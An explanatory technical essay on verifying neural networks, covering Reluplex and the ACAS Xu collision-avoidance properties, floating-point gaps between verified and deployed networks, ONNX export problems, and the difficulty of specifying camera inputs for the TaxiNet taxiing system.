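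Reluplex solved all eight queries in a comparison with five general-purpose solvers, taking at most 93 seconds for each. The queries were easy ones about two of the networks, and every query had a solution. With four hours per query, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two others solved two each, and the remaining two solved none.

### Why some networks defeat every known method

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. You can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

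The proof shows how to turn a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent the condition "a or b or c":

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

If at least one of the three is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. "Not c" is 1 − c. The network adds up the y values of its n conditions, and the sum is n only if all the conditions hold. Some extra neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. The network can therefore output n exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

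The result explains why the time needed is so unpredictable, but it concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the ACAS Xu networks in particular are hard. It also helps explain why proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may rest on hundreds of thousands of splits.

### Ten properties of the networks

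Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times in the table are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Required advice | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
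| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Holds for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds for 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out for 1 | n/a |
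| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails for 1 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Holds for 1 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | Holds for 1 | 5.5 |

For Property 3, "straight ahead and approaching" has an exact meaning:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
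| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead) |
| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | At least 3.10 radians (within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

For every input in these ranges, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. It excludes the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network and used about 52,000 splits in total.

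Property 8 failed on an input where the network's output differed from the original lookup table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Property 2 failed because the specification was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away, and this turned out to be acceptable.

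They also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. At one of the five points they tried, proving that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the answer took six seconds. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours on the same network. A larger region lets more neurons switch between their two cases.

Rounding errors in the verifier could make these proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound, but their program uses rounded numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated error every few thousand steps and repairs it if necessary, which they say increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. A later verifier, Marabou, can produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes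 a checker that does this with exact arithmetic, though more slowly.

### The networks that verifiers attempt now

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered the latest round, in 2026, which had 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

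ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark for neural network verification tools. It has 186 problems, which check Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. A tool now gets 116 seconds for each problem, whereas Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove Property 1.

Other networks in the 2026 competition are much larger:

| Networks | Kind | Parameters (weights and biases) | Inputs that can vary |
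|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small image classifiers (ViT) | Transformer, the design behind language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | Convolutional, with the same weights reused across the image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images (cGAN) | Convolutional or transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image |

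A network can be in the competition even if no one can verify it, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is large, but some of its problems change only one pixel, so many of its neurons stay in the same linear case. The transformers are tiny, but their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together, so it can't be split into linear cases like a ReLU. To keep verification manageable, they have only two or three layers and use a simpler replacement for one standard component. They classify about 60 percent of inputs correctly.

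α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines splitting with line bounds like those in the two-neuron example, and runs both on graphics processors. It automatically chooses the slopes α that make the bounds as tight as possible. One of the competition's organisers ran it on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers specially trained to make such proofs easier. With up to 1,000 seconds per problem, it left 5 percent of the problems undecided, and 14 percent for the worst network. The best network for small images classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. For 66 percent, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would make the answer wrong.

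The verifiers are part of the trusted base. Over two months, Claude Code, an AI coding agent, did most of the work on Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. The competition guards against wrong answers by deducting 150 points for each one, while a right answer earns 10. It also includes problems with known answers. One set consists of random 3-SAT problems, 50 with a solution and 50 without, converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Ladner and colleagues describe another set in which some networks have counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

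### From scaled numbers to aircraft

Property 3 is about aircraft, but the verifier receives a formula about five numbers without units. Before a network sees a measurement, other code usually rescales it, for instance by subtracting the middle of its range and dividing by the width of the range. If the aircraft's own speed can be anything from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, then 980 becomes

(980 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.3

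If the intruder's speed ranges from 0 to 1,200, the lower limit of 960 also becomes (960 − 600) / 1,200 = 0.3. The formula then requires two inputs to be at least 0.3, without showing that the two limits represent different speeds.

If the sensor reported speeds in knots and nobody converted them, it would report about 581 for an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second, and the code would scale that to −0.06. That input would fall outside the region where Property 3 applies. The verifier's proof would still be valid, but the aircraft could get the wrong advice.

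Cordeiro and colleagues call this distance between the two descriptions the embedding gap. They divide a complete system into the network f, an embedding e that turns measurements into the network's inputs, an unembedding u that turns its outputs back into something meaningful, and the rest of the program, s. To prove something about the whole system, one needs three lemmas:

| Lemma | Statement | For ACAS Xu |
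|---|---|---|
| Network | f has the network property | For scaled inputs in certain ranges, a certain output is not the lowest |
| Wrapper | For any network with that property, the network together with e and u has the solution property | With the intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" |
| System | For any component with the solution property, the program s that uses it has the program property | The aircraft don't collide |

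Verifiers such as Reluplex prove only the network lemma. The wrapper and system lemmas apply to any network with the required property, so they don't mention the weights. If engineers retrain the network, they have to run the verifier again, but the proofs of the other two lemmas remain valid.

The wrapper lemma can be difficult when the measurements are not naturally numbers. For example, the embedding may represent a switch's positions "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1. The exact formula "the input is 0 or 1" adds another pair of cases for the verifier, so people often write "between 0 and 1" instead. That is an over-approximation, so a counterexample may set the switch to 0.97, which matches neither position.

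Most verifiers take their properties in VNN-LIB format, which offers little help with any of this. The original version could refer only to the numbered inputs and outputs of a single network. Stating that one image classifier is robust at one image took a couple of thousand lines, compared with a single line of mathematics. The format also had no formal semantics. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe several networks at once, but it still describes only the networks.

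The specification language Vehicle addresses the embedding gap. A user writes the property in terms of the original problem, such as distances and speeds in real units, and includes the embedding and unembedding in the specification. Vehicle's compiler derives the low-level queries for the verifier, so the user doesn't have to scale the limits by hand. It can also translate the same property into a training objective and export it to the proof assistant Agda, where users can prove the system lemma. Cordeiro and colleagues know of no other language that does this. They also note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a rival language that doesn't address the embedding gap.

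However, Vehicle can't supply the content of the system lemma. For ACAS Xu, the lemma would require a formal model of how aircraft move and a list of properties strong enough to prevent collisions.

### Why the aircraft can still collide

The ten properties are too weak to guarantee safe advice. For example, none of them restricts what the network advises when an intruder approaches head-on from 5,000 feet, at the speeds in Property 3, with no vertical separation and "clear of conflict" as the previous advice. Property 3 begins to apply only at 1,800 feet, and Property 6 covers only intruders at least 12,000 feet away and well off to the side. A network could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still report "clear of conflict" until the intruder was 1,800 feet away.

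At that point the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in at most 0.93 seconds. Even if the network immediately advises a strong turn and the aircraft responds at once, its heading changes by less than 3 degrees. Its sideways movement is roughly half its speed times the turn rate times the square of the time:

½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

That distance is shorter than one wing of an airliner. The aircraft also cross the band from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in about 0.15 seconds, so a system that updated its advice once a second might never run the network there.

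Property 3 also doesn't require any particular turn. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would satisfy it every time, while the aircraft kept flying almost straight towards the intruder. A property that checks each output separately can't exclude this, because the problem is in the sequence of outputs.

Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop analysis, in which the advice changes the aircraft's course and the new position becomes the network's next input. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, works out which advice the network could give, and computes the aircraft's motion until the next decision. If different starting points lead to different advice, it has to follow each case. It usually over-approximates the resulting set, and the errors can build up with each decision until the set includes collisions that could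 never happen. Several tools now attempt this kind of problem, and another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for them.

Katz and colleagues had left this step for later. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran took it in 2022 and found that the prototype networks were unsafe. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see which cells could lead to one. When they couldn't prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found unsafe trajectories that also occurred with the original networks and without any cells, which meant that over-approximation hadn't produced them. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows its advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A proof of safety under such favourable assumptions would have shown little about real flights, but the collisions they found happened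 even without bad sensors, a slow response or a sudden turn by the intruder.

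## Image classifiers whose verified and deployed versions differ

The ACAS Xu proofs were about networks that compute with exact real numbers, and so are most proofs about image classifiers. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and gives every class a score. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The best-known property to prove about a classifier is local robustness, which came up briefly with ACAS Xu. For an image x* and a limit ε on how far the image may change, it requires that

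for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x*)

The expression ‖x − x*‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change in any single pixel. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.1, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of that range, which allows far more images than anyone could test. The TaxiNet example below raises the question of whether this is the right requirement for a classifier.

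Verifiers usually restate the property in terms of leads. If x* is a 7, the lead over another digit is the score for 7 minus the score for that digit. If f(x) is the list of leads and D is the set of images within ε of x*, the property becomes

for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0

where a tie counts in favour of the original answer. A verifier can then split neurons into cases or bound them with lines, as it does for ACAS Xu. But f is the idealised network, and the hardware computes a different function.

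### Why the order of additions matters

In double precision, the 64-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning libraries use by default, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision and in exact arithmetic.

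A neuron may add up hundreds of products. The order of addition doesn't affect a sum of real numbers, so the neuron's formula doesn't specify one, and the order used depends on the software. A program running on a single processor core might add from left to right. A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once, so it splits a long sum into parts and combines the partial sums. With the numbers 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ and 1, adding from left to right gives 1. If one part of the chip adds the first and third numbers while another adds the second and fourth, the result is 0 + 2 = 2.

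Libraries divide the work in different ways, and some select the method while the network is running. Cordeiro and colleagues describe software that uses the fastest algorithm for the current load. For a convolution, a layer that applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, GPU software may switch between four algorithms. The batch size, the number of images processed together, changes the load and can therefore change the order of additions. Parallel execution can also vary the order between runs, giving the same image slightly different scores.

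Rounding can also break simple mathematical properties. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286.

### A proof about the deployed network

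Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a separate verification problem for the deployed network. They write this network as r(x, E), where E is the environment: the number format, the rounding, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x, E) is the set of all results that have some chance of occurring. The property to prove is then

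for every x in D that E can represent, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0

A proof about f doesn't establish this. If the smallest lead in the region is 0.0000001, rounding may be enough to make it negative.

Many verifiers already take care over rounding, but only over their own. They compute an interval for each value and round its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the proof would still be about f. The sum above shows what can go wrong:

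| Order the verifier follows | Interval | Contains the exact result, 1? | Contains 0, which a machine may return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |

In the top row, the verifier can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so it uses the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0 to 2. In the bottom row, every step is exact, so the interval never widens. Both intervals are correct for the idealised sum, but the bottom row's doesn't contain a result that a machine using the other order would produce.

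Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds carry over to the deployed network if the machine always does its arithmetic in one known order and precision, and the verifier uses the same ones. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest result for its lower bound and the largest for its upper bound. The bounds don't carry over in general, because when the environment allows every order, there are always some inputs and some verifier order for which the interval misses a possible result.

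Finding the extreme orders is difficult. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the smallest sum. They suspect the problem is NP-hard, as a closely related one is known to be. More refined methods, such as the line bounds that α,β-CROWN uses, can miss the same results as interval arithmetic, because for a plain sum of constants they amount to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

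### Ten configurations, none sound for every deployment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues prepared versions of an MNIST classifier whose answers depend on the environment. One version classified 98.11 percent of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights. The accuracy of another depended on the library, the processor and the batch size:

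| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier sound for every deployment would not have certified any of these images as robust. All ten configurations failed this test on the version that depends on precision and on the hardest of three versions that depend on order. All ten passed on the easiest of those three, and four passed on the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

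The result for the hardest version is open to dispute, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, since nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use. But the failures on precision are enough to support their conclusion, because 32-bit and 64-bit deployments are both common.

A proof about the idealised network may give no information about the deployed one if the supplier wanted the two to differ. This matters to anyone who relies on a proof when accepting a network from an untrusted source. None of this shows that the verifiers were wrong about the idealised network.

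### What rounding does to ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found counterexamples to robustness proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

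Those images were at the edge of what the verifier could prove. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested more typical images, using three ordinary image classifiers and a certifier formally verified for exact arithmetic. He searched for counterexamples around the test images it had certified and found none at the usual values of ε. When he chose both the starting point and ε, he found counterexamples, but only for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In a version of the MNIST network with deliberately altered weights, he refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at the usual ε, even though the network was almost as accurate as before. For an altered classifier of colour photographs, he refuted 7.9 percent of the certificates.

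A standard bound on rounding errors explains the difference. If a machine adds n products wᵢxᵢ, its error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

apart from a minute extra term for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for the 784 pixels of a digit the error is at most 0.005 percent of the total size of the products. That is harmless unless large products cancel and leave a small result, as in 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Ordinary training produced networks with tiny rounding errors in all three of Murray's cases, but a verifier that reasons about real numbers can't tell whether a given network is like that.

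The bound holds for every order of additions, and Murray uses it to build a certifier for deployed networks. His method starts with a number L, the most that a lead can change per unit of distance between images. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust if each of its leads is greater than L × ε. Murray requires instead that

lead > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ limits the rounding error at the original image and E₂ limits it anywhere in the region. The machine's lead at the original image may be too high by E₁. Moving to another image in the region lowers the exact lead by at most L × ε, and the machine's result there may be too low by E₂. If the lead exceeds the sum of the three, it stays positive on the machine throughout the region.

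This avoids the search for extreme orders, because one bound covers them all. The check takes milliseconds per image. It rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it rejected few valid certificates except on the colour photographs. But the theory covers only fully connected networks with activation functions such as ReLU that add no rounding of their own, on hardware that rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq for one order of additions and relies on the textbook bound for the others. The program that performs the check is written in Python and has not been verified.

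The method also needs enough numerical precision. In a 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the same bound for 784 products rises to 47 percent. Murray found certification infeasible at that precision, but specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

### Exporting a network

The network that people train and the one they verify differ in format as well as rounding. People usually train the network as a program in a library such as PyTorch, then export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the format most verifiers read. An ONNX file describes a graph in which each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and the connections carry arrays of numbers from one operator to the next. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 ONNX operators.

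Many deployed systems run the ONNX file itself. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping the network in a separate file instead of rewriting it in the specification language. But ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution in only one sentence, which mentioned an input array, a set of weights and an output but did not explain how to calculate the output. For details of some other operators, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. The developers of a verifier and the developers of the software that runs the file must therefore each decide what an operator means.

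*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical and says ONNX has a mathematical semantics that "more or less" meets its first objective. It also says that a working group, SONNX, has begun to refine the formal definitions for safety-related systems. Any such definition will need updating because the ONNX standard keeps changing. Even a complete mathematical definition of the operators would not solve the rounding problem unless it also specified the order of additions, which ONNX does not specify.

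Errors can also enter during the export. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe several:

- Some exporters run the network once and record the operations it performs. If the program contains a branch that this run doesn't take, the exported file may lack it.
- Operators change between versions of ONNX, so the meaning of a file depends on the version it declares.
- The exported network may treat the edges of an image differently, or the program that prepares the images may scale them differently.
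- An array may be added along the wrong dimension. With ten images and ten classes, a list of ten biases fits the table of scores either way. If the software adds one bias to each image instead of one to each class, all the scores for an image shift equally, and the biases no longer affect the answer.

The software that runs the file may change the network again, for instance by merging two layers into one for speed.

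Such differences can invalidate counterexamples as well as proofs. Manino and colleagues translated ONNX networks from the verifiers' competition into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 problems. For two of the problems, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. The idealised network therefore neither over-approximates nor under-approximates the deployed one, so proofs and counterexamples don't automatically carry over.

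### Integers, fixed orders and C code

With integer arithmetic, the order of additions wouldn't affect the total, as long as no total is too large for its format. Jia and Rinard suggested this in 2020, and Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step. Many deployed networks already use 8-bit integers. Converting a network to integers changes it, so the proof has to be about the converted version. The proof also requires a different verifier, because the best-known ones reason about real numbers. Using integers is probably the cleanest way to fix the arithmetic, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in exporting the network or preparing the images.

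Another option is to keep floating-point numbers and make the machine always perform operations in the same order. PyTorch has settings that fix which algorithm it uses, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that the standard software for running ONNX files does not. Even with repeatable results, the interval bounds carry over only if the verifier follows the same order, which may be hidden in a library for one particular chip. The proof would then apply only to that environment, and the operators would have to repeat it whenever a change of hardware, library or batch size altered the order.

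Writing the network in C makes the order of operations explicit, and general software verifiers can already analyze floating-point arithmetic in C. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the problems on average and a wrong one on 3 percent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Most problems got no verdict. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They have improved since 2018, though not steadily, and checking the C code is still practical only for very small pieces of a network.

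### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, tries to avoid exporting the network. A user defines the network in Lean, in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph whose operators are all defined in Lean. Users can run the network, train it and prove things about it using the same graph. Its numbers can be exact reals, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, depending on the purpose. Lean also checks that array dimensions match and makes every expansion of an array explicit, which guards against mistakes like the misplaced biases.

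| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Derivatives for training | Proved correct for supported operators, in exact arithmetic |
| Interval bounds on the graph's outputs | Proved to contain the true values |
| Core 32-bit arithmetic as defined in Lean | Proved to match exact arithmetic followed by rounding, if no result overflows |
| Agreement between that definition and real chips | Assumed or tested |
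| Lean's built-in 32-bit numbers | Trusted |
| GPU code | Trusted or tested |

The trusted GPU code does most of the heavy computation in a modern network, including matrix multiplication (partly through Nvidia's cuBLAS library), convolution, normalisation and attention. TorchLean has theorems relating FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, to the ordinary definition, but they cover its mathematical description and not the GPU program. George and colleagues acknowledge that some of the GPU code may add numbers in an order that varies between runs. The problem Szász and colleagues identified therefore remains wherever TorchLean uses a GPU.

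Running the computation in Lean's own definition of 32-bit arithmetic would avoid the GPU but is extremely slow. One stage of training a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean. For proofs, TorchLean can use a fast outside verifier to search for bounds and then check the result in Lean. On 30 MNIST problems, TorchLean's own methods proved at most 6, while an outside verifier found bounds good enough for 13. Such results count as proved only after Lean has checked them. But the check in this experiment used Lean's fast built-in numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel can't verify, so even the checked results depended on trusting that arithmetic.

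A network already trained in PyTorch still has to be imported into TorchLean, which supports only some of PyTorch's operators. George and colleagues propose stricter testing and, eventually, verified GPU programs for the most important operators, to connect the GPU code more closely to the definitions.

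## TaxiNet and the problem of specifying camera images

All these repairs concern whether a proof that a network has a given property also holds for the network that runs. When the input comes from a camera, stating the property is the harder problem.

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera picture, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses the estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give two requirements that Boeing set for the aircraft:

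distance from the centreline ≤ 8 metres

heading error ≤ 35 degrees

Proving them requires some knowledge of how good TaxiNet's estimates are. A natural specification for the network would be

for every position s and every image x that the camera could record at s, TaxiNet(x) is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of s

Most of this is easy to put into logic. People can measure the aircraft's true position, and Păsăreanu and colleagues use the same two limits to decide when TaxiNet has misbehaved. The trouble is the phrase "that the camera could record at s". A picture of 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 216,000 numbers, and no formula picks out the lists that are photographs of this taxiway from two metres left of the line. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, note that one would have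 to define all the images that look like a runway. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

Dropping the phrase would make the specification impossible for any network to meet. If x could be any image, the specification would pair the same image with two positions ten metres apart, and a single answer can't be within a metre of both. Limiting x to the pictures in a dataset makes the specification checkable, but only by testing the network on each picture.

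### Whether a complete specification makes the network unnecessary

Bollig gives a general reason to expect this difficulty. Specifying an animal classifier completely would require writing down when a picture shows a dog, and "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

The argument fits Bollig's small network that returns the larger of two numbers, since one line of ordinary code does the same. It fits ACAS Xu less well, because the lookup table came close to a complete specification and engineers still wanted the networks, which needed less memory. A specification can also define a right answer without giving a way to find it. For example, if a network proposes proofs in Lean, a small checker can decide which ones are valid, but nobody has a program that quickly finds all valid proofs.

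So the argument is strongest when the right answer is defined only by what people would say on seeing the picture. It applies only partly to TaxiNet, which has a defined correct output but no definition of its set of inputs.

Partial specifications are often possible. Bollig mentions fairness, for example that a network deciding on loans should ignore sensitive features. If an applicant's sex is one of the inputs, a formula can require that changing it alone never changes the decision. But TaxiNet's inputs are the pixels of a photograph, and no pixel represents the weather, so nobody can write the corresponding formula.

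For simple scenes, people can write part of the missing definition. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, describe how an analysis of a landing system used the geometry of perspective to relate the aircraft's true position to its perceived position. They say the analysis gives strong guarantees but requires expertise and fits only one application.

### Regions around known photographs

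Katz and colleagues say that, because of these difficulties, researchers have mostly worked on robustness to small changes in an image. This replaces "every image of the taxiway" with "every image close to one of these photographs", which is easy to specify. The property is relevant to taxiing because earlier researchers had found sequences of small disturbances that steer an aircraft off the runway. But it covers only noise, not changes in lighting or skid marks on the tarmac.

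A larger region doesn't solve this. Suppose the centreline has brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the tarmac has brightness 100. At dusk both values halve, so the line's pixels change by 100, which puts the picture far outside any small region. A region that allows changes of 100 contains the dusk picture, but it also contains a picture in which line and tarmac both have brightness 150 and the line has vanished. TaxiNet would have to report the same position from this blank grey image, even though the image doesn't show where the line is.

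Local robustness is also a weak specification in the same way as lean-zip's round-trip theorem. A network that reported "on the centreline" for every image would be locally robust.

A robustness theorem covers all the images in boxes around particular photographs. It applies to a real flight only if every picture the camera takes falls inside one of those boxes, and a change in the light is enough to put a picture outside them.

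### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that turns an aircraft's position into a picture. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures and another learns to distinguish them from the training pictures. Training them against each other improves both.

The generator takes four numbers: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two that account for everything else that varies in the picture. The generated image goes directly into the network that estimates the position. Together, the two networks form one network with four inputs, which a verifier can analyse in much the same way as the ACAS Xu networks.

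The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator pictures from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues used a smaller position network than Boeing's and greyscale pictures of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers each. They first trained a generator of a kind that produces good images, then trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it, because verifiers could handle only the simpler one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists both simplifications as steps that made the verification tractable.

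They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the range of steering commands that any generated picture could produce, and a formula for the aircraft's motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. The result over-approximates the motion, so the proofs hold for every run with generated pictures. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If its initial heading error is less than 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

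This theorem covers only the pictures the generator can produce, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one, and in the worst match the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. They expected that the generator would almost never reproduce any of the 10,000 training pictures exactly, so the theorem probably doesn't cover even those. Combining the generator with small regions around its pictures, which they suggest as future work, would fix that.

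The specification also depended partly on people judging pictures by eye. After the first verification results, the team found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced pictures with visible flaws, so they narrowed the allowed range for each number from −1 to 1 down to −0.8 to 0.8. Removing unrealistic pictures is reasonable, but it means that people adjusted the definition of "runway picture" after seeing the verifier's results.

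Applying the theorem to a real aircraft requires assuming that every picture from its camera has a close enough match among the generated ones, and that the controller responds to both in the same way. The distance measurements support this for one stretch of simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

### From counted errors to a system-level probability

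Păsăreanu and colleagues left images out of their formal model and replaced the camera and the network with measured error rates. To get these rates, they ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it confused one position with another. The formal model has five classes of distance from the line and three of heading, and at each step it draws TaxiNet's estimate at random according to the error rates.

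The following calculation uses their rates and their rules for the controller and the aircraft. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. If it turns right once, it ends up right of the line and pointing right. If it then turns right again, the formal model counts this as exceeding the 35-degree limit. The controller turns right for either of two combinations of estimates:

| Estimates that cause a right turn | First decision (centred, straight) | Second decision (right of line, pointing right) |
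|---|---|---|
| Centred, pointing left | 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256 | 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363 |
| Left of line, pointing straight or left | 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010 | 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.266 | 0.0368 |

The factor 0.304, for instance, comes from 2,139 of the 7,035 pictures with a straight heading, which TaxiNet misread as pointing left. The probability of two wrong right turns in a row is

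0.266 × 0.0368 ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. The corresponding sequence of left turns adds almost nothing, so the aircraft has about a 1 percent chance of breaking the heading requirement within two decisions. PRISM, a tool that computes such probabilities automatically, handles 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network makes no difference, because the network is not in the formula.

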